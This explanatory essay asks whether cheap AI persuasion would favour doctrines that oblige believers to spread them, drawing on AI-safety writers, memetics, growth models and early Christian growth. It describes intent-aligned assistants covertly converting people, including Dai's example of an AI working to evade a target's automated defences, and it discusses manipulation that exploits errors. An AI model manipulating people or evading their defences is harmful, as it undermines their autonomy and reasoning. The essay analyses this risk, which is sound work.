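# Does cheap AI persuasion favour values that tell people to spread them?

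## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Moral, religious and political views differ in how strongly they oblige people to win converts, and some don't oblige them to at all. Since at least 2018, a few writers on AI safety (the study of how advanced AI could do great harm, and how to prevent it) have worried about how cheap, effective persuasion by AI would affect people's values. One worry is that it would favour the views that most strongly oblige people to win converts, whether or not those views are true. If that went far enough, it could settle what humanity values before people have finished thinking about it.

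Suppose Anna holds a doctrine that says everyone who understands it ought to bring others to it. She asks her AI assistant, which can write in her name, to convert her friend Ben, taking as many months as it needs, and to make him want to pass the doctrine on. The assistant reads years of their messages, finds that Ben responds more to personal stories than to arguments, and writes to him accordingly. If this works, Ben will believe he has the same duty as Anna, and he already has an assistant of his own that could help him carry it out. Anna's neighbour Carla has an equally good assistant, but she thinks people should find their own way in such matters, and it has never occurred to her to ask it to convert anyone.

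Anna's assistant is working as intended. It is an intent-aligned AI, meaning that it tries to do what the person directing it wants, whatever that person's values are. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out this idea in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he contrasted it with the stereotypical failure, a system at cross purposes with humanity that tries, say, to make a great many paperclips. His 2018 definition deliberately leaves out the problem of working out which thing is right. He wrote that an aligned AI would try to work that out and, like a human, might or might not succeed.

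Christiano favours a plan in which people answer questions of value themselves and use AI to help. In a 2021 discussion he said he hoped for a society of humans who can mature freely, in ways they themselves approve of, while keeping enough control to act later on whatever they conclude is right. He expected most people to strongly prefer this to an AI built to reach the right conclusions about everything. The plan is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to finish moral philosophy before building powerful AI, or any company to build its own answers into the AI.

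The plan relies heavily on moral reflection, the process by which people work out, alone or with others, what they would value after more thought and information. Christiano wants the outcome of that process to stay independent of who wins contests for power and influence, an aim he calls decoupling. But intent alignment alone does not secure this independence. An intent-aligned AI takes its operator's wants as given and works to fulfil them. If those wants mostly reflect whose AI assistant reached the operator first, the AI will serve them as faithfully as it would wants formed by careful thought. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has pressed this point for years, complained in an online comment that the AI-risk community had latched onto aligning AI with human values or intent, and that few people were thinking even a few steps ahead to "what if we succeeded".

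### The six premises

Getting from Anna and Ben to the values of humanity takes six premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Views differ in how strongly they urge conversion. A proselytizing view is a set of values or beliefs that tells its holders to convert others; a modest view gives them no duty to do so, or only a weak one. The difference matters only if it shows up in numbers, which makes this partly a historical question: have views that seek converts outgrown others in the past?
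2. AI makes conversion effort cheap and effective. Missionaries and canvassers run out of hours, and software does not. How well AI can change people's minds, and how cheaply, is a matter for experiments.
3. Converts inherit both the duty and the tool. Ben does not merely agree with Anna; he goes on to do what she did, by the same means. A simple growth model can show why a view might outgrow others in this way, and observed cases can show whether people already use AI to win converts who then do the same.
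4. Success depends too little on truth. If the better-supported view usually won, a contest between persuaders would be a good thing to have. So a great deal turns on whether cheaper persuasion favours truer views.
5. Defences do not cancel the effect. Ben's own AI might have warned him about Anna's messages. Carla might have answered in kind, or proposed a truce. Can people's own AI filters stop unwanted conversion, and can modest views keep up by imitation or by agreement?
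6. The process outruns moral reflection and then becomes fixed. Fixed here means value lock-in, a point after which the values of all powerful actors are very unlikely to leave a much narrower range than was open before. It remains to ask whether selection could finish before reflection does, and whether the result would last.

These premises describe a case of cultural selection, in which ideas become more or less common because they differ in how well they spread and how well people keep them. This depends on the transmission rate, which is the number of people a holder of a view converts per unit of time, and on retention, which is how long people keep the view. A duty to convert others raises the transmission rate directly. It may not improve retention, and a doctrine with such a duty could well lose people faster than one without it.

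Each premise plays a different role in the argument. If converts do not go on to convert others, Anna gains Ben and the spread ends there, so AI persuasion is a stronger form of advertising. If converts do recruit others but true views have a large edge, the compounding growth is welcome, because it brings people towards the truth faster than unaided argument would. If defences work, the growth stalls. If every premise holds except permanence, the world has a bad few decades and may then recover, which is a serious harm but a much more ordinary one.

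The argument does not assume that Anna's assistant lies to Ben. The assistant could give Anna an advantage over Carla just by choosing, from all the honest things one could say for a doctrine, the ones most likely to move Ben, and keeping at it for a year. It could also turn to manipulation, meaning influence that works by causing errors the person would reject if they saw how it was done. The more effective manipulation is, the more worrying the argument becomes.

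Most public worry about AI persuasion is about propaganda from a government or a company. That danger is real, but a propaganda campaign is limited by its owner's budget and stops if the owner loses power or interest. No one is in charge in Anna's case. She has no plan for humanity and may never think beyond a handful of friends. The pattern appears only when many people each act on their own convictions, so stopping any one of them would change very little.

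A misaligned AI that persuades people to serve its own ends is another, separate danger. Better alignment would fix that, but it would not help with Anna's assistant, which would spread her values more effectively if it were more devoted to what she wants. Giving everyone equally good AI does not obviously help either, because Carla has the same assistant and does not use it.

### From Dai's warnings to Barnes's essay

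Dai described several parts of the argument in a 2018 post on two neglected problems in human-AI safety. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, still lists the post among the most relevant on its *Human-AI Safety* page. One of the problems is accidental. Machine-learning systems tend to be reliable in conditions close to those they learned from and erratic elsewhere, and Dai suspected that human values are similar. A well-meaning AI could put people in new situations faster than their moral thinking can adapt. If asked for help with a moral question, it could also give arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

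The other problem is deliberate manipulation, which is closer to Anna's case. In a world with many AIs, each aligned with a different owner, every owner has a reason to use AI to shift other people's values in ways that suit the owner. Dai thought manipulators had the advantage over defenders. An AI can learn to manipulate because success is easy to measure by checking whether the target now accepts the values or has started acting on them. No comparable test separates manipulation from useful information, so an AI has no equally clear way to learn to defend against it.

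Dai then added that people with simple values, or who believe their values are simple, would have a substantial advantage over people with complicated values and moral doubts, both in changing others and in protecting themselves. This is already a claim about selection, but for simplicity and certainty, whereas the six premises describe selection for a duty to convert. The two probably go together fairly often, because someone with serious moral doubts is poorly suited to converting others.

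Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, moved the discussion from individual targets to whole populations. It opens with Dai's forecast of a system that would take any conclusion, including a moral one, and a target audience, and return the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. Kokotajlo lists six kinds of tool: analyzers that test and target messages, feeders that choose what people read, chatbots, coaches that advise a human persuader on what to say, drugs that make people suggestible, and inputs crafted to make another AI change sides. Anna's assistant combines the chatbot and the coach.

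Kokotajlo adds a comparison between ideologies and species. Some are confined to a niche and others spread, in an equilibrium that holds until the climate changes, and persuasion tools would be such a change. An ideology's supporters would use the tools to harden fellow adherents against rival ideologies and to recruit outsiders. He thinks the tools need not be very good for this to matter. An analyzer that gives an idea a 10% higher replication rate is already a big deal in his view, and so is a coach that makes a request 30% more likely to succeed. He thought it possible but not probable that truth would rise to the top once every side had powerful argument-making software, because two decades of widespread internet use did not seem to have had that effect.

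In Kokotajlo's version, however, the advantage comes from access to the tools. If all ideologies had equally powerful tools, he wrote, the overall balance of power might not change. He expected fewer and stronger ideologies because the tools would be unevenly distributed, bigger ideologies have more money and data to build them with, and the tools improve with use. The resulting growth would compound, but it would favour size, so a large ideology whose adherents did little to spread it could beat a small one with zealous adherents. Unlike *Persuasion Tools*, the argument from Anna's case holds that even equal tools would change the balance, because adherents differ in how much they would use them.

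A reader objected that the number of ideologies might stay roughly constant while each became stickier, and Kokotajlo conceded that he had perhaps been wrong to emphasise the number. Christiano replied that the issue is which values win people over under a given technology, and is not really about AI. Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation, expected persuasion to progress gradually and defences to improve alongside it, and gave 5% credence to the problem mattering more than AI alignment.

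The loop itself appears in a 2021 exchange between Dai and Christiano about how people might protect themselves from hostile messages. Dai asked Christiano to imagine an attacker who tells an AI to interact with him in the attacker's name, possibly over a very long time. The AI's goal is to maximise the chance that Christiano will come to believe in some religion, ideology or moral theory X and "then start spreading X to his friends". Implicitly, the AI must also avoid being flagged by Christiano's automated defences. The conversation would look like an ordinary one about philosophy or about what people ought to do.

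Dai's example differs from the earlier warnings in two ways. The AI is doing exactly what its user asked, and the user wants each convert to go on to convert others. Dai used the example to test Christiano's proposed defences, which the two then debated. He made no claim about what would happen if millions of people gave such instructions, and he did not specify that Paul would use AI to spread X. If Paul only talks to his friends, he spreads X no faster than any enthusiastic person would. Later rounds of conversion take as little effort as the first only if Paul and each convert after him also hand the job to an AI assistant.

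The clearest argument that AI persuasion would select for zeal is in Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), though it takes up only a few lines of a long essay. Barnes, an AI safety researcher, drew heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, who also writes about the long-run effects of AI, but warns that the essay does not necessarily represent his views. She argues that ideologies already compete, and that their success depends in part on how aggressively they spread themselves, for example by encouraging adherents to indoctrinate others, and on how well they keep the adherents they have. This selection is weaker today because success also depends on truth and chance, and because ideas change as people pass them on, even from parents to children. Highly effective persuasion would help ideologies keep adherents and be passed on more accurately, and would make their truth matter less to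 their success. She therefore expects "more reliable selection for ideologies that aggressively spread themselves".

Barnes rightly puts more weight than Anna's story does on retaining converts and passing the doctrine on accurately. A doctrine's growth cannot compound for long, however hard its members work, if half the converts leave within a year or if the tenth convert in the chain believes something quite different from the first. Selection needs copies that last and resemble the original. An AI that coaches believers every day could help keep them in the faith and keep their beliefs close to the original doctrine. Barnes imagines one future in which a virtual preacher, in the style of a televangelist, helps people maintain their faith.

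Barnes also took the consequences further than Kokotajlo had. People who fear manipulation by someone else's AI have a reason to let themselves and their children see only material that matches their own ideology. At the extreme, she imagined either stable authoritarianism or completely isolated ideological "clades", a biologist's word for separate branches of a family tree. More generally, she expected this isolation to leave people unable to reflect together on moral questions. She thought there was probably a point of no return, after which whoever controls the persuasive systems can co-opt any attempt to make AI truthful. If people adopt truth-tracking assistants before then, the assistants can protect them.

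Barnes defined three levels of persuasive capability and estimated, in what she called "very made-up numbers", how likely each was to become technically possible at least a year before AI could do long-horizon strategic planning. After that point, she thought, power-seeking AI would be the bigger concern. Her estimates assumed something like $100 million of dedicated effort, which she calculated would pay for 30 million ten-minute training conversations with people paid $20 an hour. She gave a 15% probability to highly competent persuasion, meaning that a person who knows the AI may be lying still has an even chance, after talking to it for as long as they like, of trusting it above other sources for the next few days. She gave 30% to a companion bot that has an even chance, after some months, of forming an emotional bond with its user and influencing their opinions about as much as a charismatic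 and opinionated partner would. She also gave 30% to an assistant bot that has an even chance of becoming the adviser its user turns to on questions they cannot check, and the filter for most of what they read.

She had substantial reasons for doubt. Our ancestors probably faced strong selection for resisting manipulation, so there should be few easy ways to manipulate people now. MKUltra, the American programme of experiments in mind control, had achieved little. Political canvassing in the United States seemed to have very small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Her impression was that past alarms about declining public reasoning had mostly been wrong. Many strange beliefs may signal group membership and hardly affect what people do. But she made one large qualification, which was that existing persuasion involves little personal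 time. An AI that someone talks to every day may be more comparable to a spouse or a close friend than to a canvasser who visits for a few minutes. All this evidence predates the wide use of chatbots, so it is now weaker evidence about what AI can do than about how hard people are to persuade.

Kokotajlo replied that Barnes had set the bar too high. He described a mundane world with no charismatic chatbots, in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and ideological media twice as effective, and he thought that world really dangerous. The ideologies with access to the latest technology again win in it.

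Barnes's central scenario for ten years ahead was fairly mild. In it, some people with money or technical skill use AI to start odd cults, and about 1% of the population has given money to one or regularly chats with its AI. Authoritarian states tighten their hold, democracies grow somewhat more polarised, and the world is on track for a conventional alignment failure anyway. She judged the threat from persuasion to be significantly smaller than standard alignment failure, "maybe 10x smaller". A note in the essay adds that, counted another way, perhaps a quarter of the scenarios that resemble alignment failure would have a significant society-wide persuasion component. The two figures are compatible because the lower one covers persuasion as a problem separate from alignment, while the higher one includes the overlap.

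Barnes gave both figures for AI persuasion as a whole, including state propaganda, commercial companions and assistants that flatter their users. The argument in the six premises covers only one part of that, selection for zealous ideologies, so its figure should presumably be smaller. But she wrote at the top of the essay that it focused too much on whether dangerous persuasion would arrive before misaligned AI. She suggested that the bigger risk might be in a world that solves alignment in the narrow sense but still lacks the philosophical competence to keep persuasion from damaging its moral reflection. Anna and Ben live in such a world, and Barnes gave no separate figure for it.

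## Why might a view that tells people to spread it outgrow others?

Barnes's expectation that strong persuasion would select for aggressive ideologies rests on a theory of culture much older than her essay. Cultural selection needs only three conditions: people must differ in their cultural traits, some traits must spread more easily than others, and people must learn traits from one another. *Acculturation orientations affect the evolution of a multicultural society*, a paper on migration and cultural change, takes these conditions from the theory of natural selection. A trait can spread this way without being true or helping the person who holds it.

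### Ideas that make people pass them on

The best-known version of the theory comes from the zoologist Richard Dawkins, who coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of cultural transmission, such as a tune, a catch-phrase or a belief. He thought successful memes needed the same qualities as successful genes: longevity, fecundity (how fast copies multiply) and copying-fidelity. He considered fecundity much more important than how long any one copy lasts. But he also gave Jewish religious law as an example of a set of memes that can last for thousands of years, which he attributed mostly to written records.

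A note in the 1989 edition gives a small example of success that may have little to do with merit. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suggested that the s and k sounds in "sake" are easier to hear. A child who doesn't know the words therefore picks up the wrong ones from whoever in the room is singing them. The child doesn't prefer the wrong words and would sing the right ones if they were as easy to hear.

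His discussion of priests comes closest to Anna's case. He supposed that a meme's success depends critically on how much time people spend transmitting it. If marriage took up time that a priest could otherwise spend influencing his flock, a rule of celibacy could spread, even though it leaves priests with no children to pass it on to. In this example, the priest's time limits how far the meme spreads, and AI removes that limit.

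A doctrine can create a duty to convert others without stating one. In his *Scientific American* column *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter discussed in 1983 a belief system made of two claims, that anyone who does not believe the system will burn in hell and that everyone has a duty to save others from suffering. Neither claim mentions spreading the system, but a kind person who accepts both will try to convert everyone they know. Susan Blackmore, in *The Power of the Meme Meme*, recalls that readers sent Hofstadter texts that used bait and hooks to get people to copy them. The hook in the two-claim system is the believer's own kindness, so looking for bad motives would not protect anyone against it. An intent-aligned AI working for such a believer would be helping someone who sincerely wants to save their friends.

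Aaron Lynch, a former physicist, sorted effects like these into types in *Thought Contagion* (1996). The statistician Cosma Shalizi noted in a review that Lynch considered only ideas that affect their holders in ways that make the ideas more likely to spread. Lynch counted seven ways this can happen, and *Seven Modes of Memetic Transmission*, an online summary, lists their names. A belief can lead its holders to have more children (quantity parental) or make their children more likely to adopt it (efficiency parental). Anna's doctrine spreads by the proselytic mode, in which holders recruit outsiders. In the preservational mode, holders keep the belief longer, and in the adversative mode, they attack rival beliefs or the people who hold them. The last two modes depend on the hearer, who may find the idea well founded (cognitive advantage) or expect to gain from adopting it (motivational).

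Only cognitive advantage has much to do with truth, and even then an idea just has to seem well founded. A doctrine could succeed in the other six ways with no evidence behind it. Lynch's list also implies that a view can grow without recruiting outsiders, for example if its holders have large families or seldom leave. Recruiting outsiders gives a view an advantage only if it makes the view grow faster than these other routes do.

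A view that tells people to spread it probably does outgrow others, because its holders also pass it to people other than their children. In *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman distinguished vertical transmission (from parent to child) from horizontal transmission (between people of the same generation). A view that spreads only vertically can grow no faster than its holders can raise children. If they have twice as many children as everyone else, and every child keeps the view, the ratio of holders to non-holders doubles once a generation. Growing from 1% of the population to half then takes between six and seven doublings, or about 200 years if a generation lasts 30.

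Horizontal transmission isn't limited in this way. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued that once people learn from others besides their parents, an idea can spread even if it causes its holders to have fewer children, as in the celibacy example. But ideas that spread this way may be less stable. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* contrasts animal traditions learned from peers, which can change very easily, with those learned from parents, which can be very stable. If human beliefs are similar, a doctrine should lose adults like Ben more easily than people who grew up in it.

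Much of the later research on cultural evolution studied the people who receive ideas, for example whom they trust and whether they follow the majority. *Cultural traits operating in senders are driving forces of cultural evolution* (Enquist, Jansson and colleagues, 2024) examines the people who send them. It defines a sender trait as a cultural trait that affects how well its holder passes things on, such as persuasiveness or the motivation to persuade. In its mathematical model, people are born without the trait and pick it up from holders, though non-holders can talk them out of it. The trait persists if holders win people over faster than non-holders win them back, by a margin greater than the death rate. With an average life of 50 years, the margin has to be more than 0.02 a year, which is a low bar because it amounts to each holder gaining one net convert in a lifetime.

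When sender traits exclude each other, as open support for rival parties does, only the most effective one can survive in the model. But among competing receiver traits, the one that most reduces transmission wins, because a person with a habit of not listening rarely takes in the case for dropping it. So the theory gives some reason to expect senders to become more insistent while receivers become less open-minded, which fits Barnes's fear of isolated ideological communities.

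A duty to convert others achieves little if the convert is bad at it. In one version of Enquist and colleagues' model, people who meet a skilled sender adopt the goal of acquiring the skill, but have to learn it by their own efforts. If the skill is hard to learn, most of the population ends up with the goal and without the skill. This would happen in a church whose members all agreed that they should evangelise, but were mostly too shy or inarticulate to do it. Ben's assistant removes the need to learn the skill. In a later essay, *Viruses of the Mind*, Dawkins explained that computers are wide open to self-replicating programs because they copy data accurately and faithfully follow the instructions in it. People do both much less reliably. An assistant that does what Ben asks partly makes up for people's unreliability in following instructions, because Ben only has to give the instruction.

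### What survives if minds do not copy ideas

The main objection to memetics is that minds do not copy ideas the way cells copy genes. The anthropologist Dan Sperber has argued that hearers rebuild an idea from partial evidence, using what they already believe and what they find natural. Someone who retells a joke usually remembers the situation and the punchline and makes up the rest. The new version resembles the old one partly because both tellers know how jokes go. If Sperber is right, ideas drift towards versions that are easy to rebuild, and this drift may matter more than how hard anyone tries to spread them. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* describes a related approach that models the study of culture on medical epidemiology. Epidemics happen although human bodies did not evolve to transmit viruses, and culture may likewise spread through minds that evolved for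 other purposes.

Dawkins had seen part of the difficulty. He admitted he was on shaky ground about copying-fidelity, because scientists tend to change an idea whenever they pass it on. By 1989 he was not sure that human culture could support a form of Darwinism. His answer was to define the meme as only the part of an idea that everyone who holds it shares. If some people believe A but not B, and others believe B but not A, then A and B are separate memes.

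Ben could accept Anna's doctrine but drop the duty to spread it. Suppose half of all converts do that. Each holder who keeps the duty then has to make two converts, on average, to leave one successor who also keeps it. If they make fewer, the doctrine may collect a large, inactive membership and then stop growing. So the argument doesn't require converts to copy the doctrine word for word, but enough of them must keep the duty when they rebuild the doctrine. They may well not, because pressing a doctrine on friends is awkward and people may tend to leave that part out.

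Enquist and colleagues answer the general worry about fidelity by pointing out that most people learn to read, do arithmetic and drive cars quite accurately, though many such skills are too recent for people to have evolved to learn them. People learn them in small steps, with practice and guidance. Daily coaching by an AI could teach a doctrine in the same way, whereas most human persuasion involves far less tutoring.

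Warren and Power (2015), in *It's contagious*, argue that using contagion as a metaphor for the spread of ideas leads to magical thinking, and that it should be no more than a simile. The warning applies to any model that treats conversion like infection, because people have reasons for changing their minds but not for catching a virus. But such models only count who holds which view. The count is the same whether Ben copied the doctrine, rebuilt it or reasoned his way to it, so we can't use it to explain why he accepted it.

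Ideas also differ from genes because people acquire their genes once but can abandon an idea and take it up again. An idea's success therefore depends on retention as well as spread, as Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson (2009) argue in *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique*. In their model, if people have many chances to learn, a single score combining retention and spread can predict which ideas win in the long run. If people have few chances, there may be no such score. AI persuasion looks closer to the case with many chances, since people who talk to an assistant every day have many occasions to adopt or drop a view. Researchers still dispute whether "cultural fitness" is a coherent notion, and Ramsey and De Block defend it in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*

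Some converts may never have been very convinced. *The Big Man Mechanism*, which models how followers copy prestigious leaders, allows for followers who go along with a leader temporarily and later revert to what they learned as children. If they all revert, none of the leader's influence reaches the next generation. The same would be true of an AI assistant that could get people to agree but not to stay convinced.

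### A model of the growth

Nobody has measured the conversion rates that a growth model of AI persuasion needs, so every parameter value in the calculations is illustrative.

Let x be the share of people who hold a proselytizing view, and suppose that everyone else holds a modest one. People meet at random. Holders of the proselytizing view convert some of the outsiders they meet, and holders of the modest view win a few people over as well, though fewer. The difference between the two transmission rates is the net conversion advantage, s. A conversion requires a meeting between a holder and an outsider, and such meetings occur in proportion to x(1 − x). The yearly change in the share is therefore

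dx/dt = s·x(1 − x)

This gives an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow while there are few people who hold the view and can convert others, fastest when half the population holds it, and slow again when few people are left to convert.

The odds, meaning the ratio of holders to non-holders, grow as e^(st), where t is the time in years. Growing from 1% to 50% of people raises the odds from 1/99 to 1, which takes about 4.6/s years. With s = 0.1 a year, ten holders living among outsiders gain one net convert a year between them, and reaching 50% takes about 46 years. With s = 1 a year, each holder gains one a year, and it takes 4.6 years. A view that begins with one person in a million needs about 138 years at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one, so a start ten thousand times smaller takes only three times as long. Kokotajlo expected big ideologies to win because they could afford better tools,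 but in this model a tiny group with a higher s overtakes them fairly soon.

The equation is standard. *Model 13*, a tutorial on modelling cultural evolution, shows that the simplest epidemic model and the simplest model of biased cultural transmission are the same process under different names. Some evidence also suggests that the equation describes how people take things up. Henrich (2001) found that models in which people learn only from their own experience do not generally produce the S-shaped curves that dominate research on the spread of innovations, whereas models with biased transmission consistently do. An S-shaped curve isn't evidence that people adopt things for bad reasons, because copying what works would produce the same curve.

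To see what AI changes, it helps to split the transmission rate into parts:

transmission rate = effort × contacts per unit of effort × success per contact

Suppose Anna spends 50 hours a year trying to convert people, has one serious conversation an hour, and succeeds once in 500 conversations. Her transmission rate is 50 × 1 × 0.002, or 0.1 converts a year. Carla is just as persuasive but spends only one hour a year on it, so her rate is 0.002. Now suppose AI turns each hour of effort into ten equally good conversations. Anna's rate rises to 1 and Carla's to 0.02. The difference between them grows from about 0.1 to about 1, so the share of people who hold Anna's view rises from 1% to 50% in under five years instead of 47.

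Equal tools have this effect only if they multiply effort. If every assistant promoted its owner's values by default, and this won Anna and Carla each one extra convert a year, the difference between them would stay at about 0.1 and the climb would still take 47 years.

AI most obviously lets people make more contacts with the same effort, and it may also make each contact more likely to succeed. People still have to make the effort, and how much they make depends largely on their views. But AI may change how many people make any effort at all. A believer who would never knock on a neighbour's door may be willing to type one sentence to an assistant. If half the members of a church now do this, where a tenth used to evangelise, five times as many of them are recruiting. The same convenience could also narrow the gap by helping views that don't tell people to spread them. Carla may mildly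 wish that more people shared her outlook, and she may be willing to click once to promote it even if she wouldn't give up an evening.

Real populations hold many views, and the same equation extends to any number of them. Each view grows if its transmission rate is above the population's average and shrinks if it is below. The average rises at a speed equal to the variance of the rates across people, which is the cultural counterpart of a theorem about natural selection that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. So the population becomes more zealous until holders of all the remaining views promote them equally hard. This result is no reason to expect any particular doctrine to win.

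Competition between groups could work against this. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* describes how a cultural trait can also spread by helping the groups that adopt it survive and grow. A community that did little except recruit would presumably do badly in that competition. But groups usually take a long time to fail, and if s were anywhere near 1, the doctrine would have spread well beyond the group by then.

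A more serious doubt is whether one persuasive contact can be enough. According to *Model 13*, unusual beliefs often need repeated exposure, and *Complex Contagion Features without Social Reinforcement* describes threshold models, in which people cannot change until enough of their contacts already have. Rare views spread slowly under such rules. If each conversion required meetings with two different holders, growth would be proportional to x²(1 − x), and the climb from 1% to 50% at s = 1 would take about 103 years instead of 4.6. Close-knit communities would reduce this delay, because their members keep meeting the same few converts. The speed of growth therefore depends heavily on whether a hundred conversations with Anna's assistant affect Ben like a hundred exposures or like one.

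### Converts who leave and people nobody can reach

In the simple equation, any positive s eventually wins over everyone, which no doctrine has ever done. A more realistic version needs two brakes. Let β be the transmission rate of the proselytizing view, μ the rate at which its holders leave, and h the share of people who will never accept it. Then

dx/dt = β·x(1 − h − x) − μ·x

While the view is rare, each holder makes β(1 − h) converts a year and stays for 1/μ years on average. The view grows only if holders more than replace themselves, which requires β(1 − h)/μ > 1. Its share then settles at 1 − h − μ/β. With β = 0.5 and μ = 0.2, holders stay for five years on average, and each makes 2.5 converts in that time if everyone is open to the view. The view levels off at 60% of the population. If 30% of people are out of reach (h = 0.3), it levels off at 30%, and if h exceeds 0.6, it cannot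 grow.

| Illustrative case | β | μ | Final share if h = 0.3 | Value of h above which the view cannot grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30% | 0.60 |
| Ten times the conversion | 5 | 0.2 | 66% | 0.96 |
| Half the departures | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Ten times the conversion and ten times the departures | 5 | 2 | 30% | 0.60 |

In the second case, it becomes harder to contain a doctrine by protecting people from it. Protecting 60% of the population is enough at the starting point, but with ten times the conversion it takes 96%. In the third case, no one converts anybody faster than before, yet the final share still rises from 30% to 50%, which supports Barnes's emphasis on keeping adherents. The last case would support a sceptic. If people whom an AI converts in a tenth of the time also leave in a tenth of the time, the doctrine reaches the same final share sooner.

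In *Social network architecture and the maintenance of deleterious cultural traits*, Yeaman, Schick and Lehmann found a threshold of the same form for misinformation. In their model, a bad idea spreads faster when people communicate more often and pick it up more easily. People discard it faster when they re-examine their ideas more often and when the idea is worse. By their formula, an idea that listeners adopt in 30% of contacts survives at the baseline rate of communication only if its value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.7. With three times as much communication, it survives if its value is above 0.1.

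The study tested whether new communications technology matters more because people communicate more or because different people are in touch. Tripling the rate of communication raised the average burden of bad ideas from 0.059 to 0.231 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving to a network in which a few people have very many connections raised it only to 0.079, about as much as an 18% increase in communication would have. If this carries over to AI, the amount of persuasion should matter more than any new links between people.

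Yeaman and colleagues also found that uneven scrutiny helps bad ideas. When they let some people re-examine their ideas often and others rarely, without changing the average, the burden rose from 0.079 to as much as 0.444. Much of the frequent re-examination had no effect, because the people doing it usually had no bad ideas left to discard. Whether those people were well connected made almost no difference. The average value of μ may therefore make a population look safer than it is if a few people do most of the doubting. A broadcaster that everyone listens to increased the burden only if it discarded bad ideas less often than its audience did, as an AI preacher with standing instructions would.

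### When attention runs out

None of these models includes a limit on how much persuasion a person can take in. Dawkins thought memes compete heavily for time, since a brain can do only one or a few things at once. Cheap AI should intensify this competition. If Ben has an hour a day for conversations about how to live, and other people's assistants already fill it, Anna's assistant can reach him only by displacing one of them.

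From that point a view's share of the messages matters, and the total number does not. Let m be the proselytizing view's share of all persuasive messages, and let a be how often a person changes view or at least reconsiders it. If people who reconsider choose between the views in proportion to the messages they have received, then

dx/dt = a(m − x)

The view's share of the population moves towards its share of the messages, m. With a = 0.1, people reconsider once every ten years on average, and if m stays fixed, the gap between the two shares halves about every seven years.

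In practice m rises as the view gains holders, because they send messages too. Suppose each holder of the proselytizing view sends five messages for every one sent by a holder of the modest view. At 1% of the population they send almost 5% of the messages, and at 50% they send 83%. With a = 0.1, the view takes about 18 years to grow from 1% to 50%. If AI then lets everyone send ten times as many messages, each side's share stays the same and the growth still takes 18 years. If only the holders of the proselytizing view use the AI, each sends fifty messages for every one sent by a holder of the modest view, and the growth takes about 8 years. Even if they sent every message that anyone received, it would take nearly 7 years, because growth is also limited by how often people reconsider their views.

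Making persuasion easier for everyone therefore speeds up selection only while people still differ in how much effort they put into it and their audiences still have attention to spare. If AI made persuasion so easy that Carla did as much of it as Anna, each view's share of the messages would equal its share of the population, and selection would stop. If audiences ran out of attention first, Anna's doctrine would keep gaining on Carla's, but more messages from both sides would not make it gain faster.

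More persuasive AI could still speed up the view's spread after that by raising a. If people reconsidered their views ten times as often, the 18-year climb would take less than two years. AI could also increase the total attention available if people start spending hours a day talking to companion bots.

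## Have views that seek converts outgrown others in the past?

Most of the data for checking the growth models against history comes from religions. Some religions have sought converts for two thousand years while others have hardly tried, and censuses, surveys and churches have counted their members. Early Christianity is the usual example of a view that grew from almost nothing by conversion.

### From a thousand Christians to six million

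In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark estimated how fast early Christianity grew. Earlier scholars had assumed that only mass conversions, perhaps prompted by miracles, could turn a small sect into the religion of an empire, according to Astral Codex Ten's review of the book. Stark answered that steady growth was enough. His estimate starts with 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and reaches about 6 million in AD 300, roughly a tenth of the Roman Empire's population, which requires growth of 40% a decade, or about 3.4% a year. If births among Christians only balanced deaths, every 30 Christians together had to gain one net convert a year. The slower rate in the growth model was three times as high, with every ten holders gaining one convert a year.

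Critics have questioned both ends of the estimate. The New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman thinks Stark started too high. The New Testament indicates that about 20 of Jesus's followers came to believe in his resurrection soon after his death, and *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, on the Ehrman Blog, calculates that going from 20 people to 6 million by 312 requires growth of 56% a decade. That is still only one net convert a year for every 22 Christians. An error in the final number matters even less. If there were 3 million Christians in 300 rather than 6 million, Stark's rate would fall from 40% a decade to 36%.

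Keith Hopkins, a historian of Rome, raised a more basic difficulty in *Christian Number and Its Implications* (1998). He redrew Stark's figures as a graph and called them "guesstimates, not facts". He считed the line of constant growth as an arbitrary but useful benchmark. Actual growth may have been faster at first, faster later, or uneven. Anyone can draw a steady curve between two points, so the curve is no evidence that growth was steady or that preaching caused it. The Ehrman Blog's *The Rate of Christian Growth* reports that most historians of the period did not find Stark's theories about the causes very persuasive, though Ehrman considers the arithmetic the most compelling part of Stark's book.

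Hopkins was more interested in what the curve would imply if it were roughly right. It gives only about 7,000 Christians in the year 100 and just over 200,000 in the year 200, or 0.35% of a population of 60 million. Herodian's political history of the empire, written in the early third century, doesn't mention them. A view that grows at a constant rate can therefore look negligible for a very long time. At the same growth rate, the curve adds nearly 6 million Christians over the next hundred years. It gives more than a million by 250, when the emperor Decius began systematic persecution, and Hopkins thought the religion was by then too embedded to stamp out easily.

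However, early Christianity is not a pure test of the duty to convert others, because it had other advantages. Hopkins placed most of its growth in the third century and the period after Constantine's conversion. In the later period, the Church was allied with the Roman state, which gave people worldly reasons to convert. Unlike most rival religions, Christianity also demanded exclusive loyalty. A polytheist could turn to a new god and keep the old ones, so one temple's gain was not necessarily another's loss. But a committed Christian was supposed to abandon the other temples. This would have made Christianity grow at its rivals' expense even if every religion had been equally keen to recruit.

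### What a full-time missionary achieves

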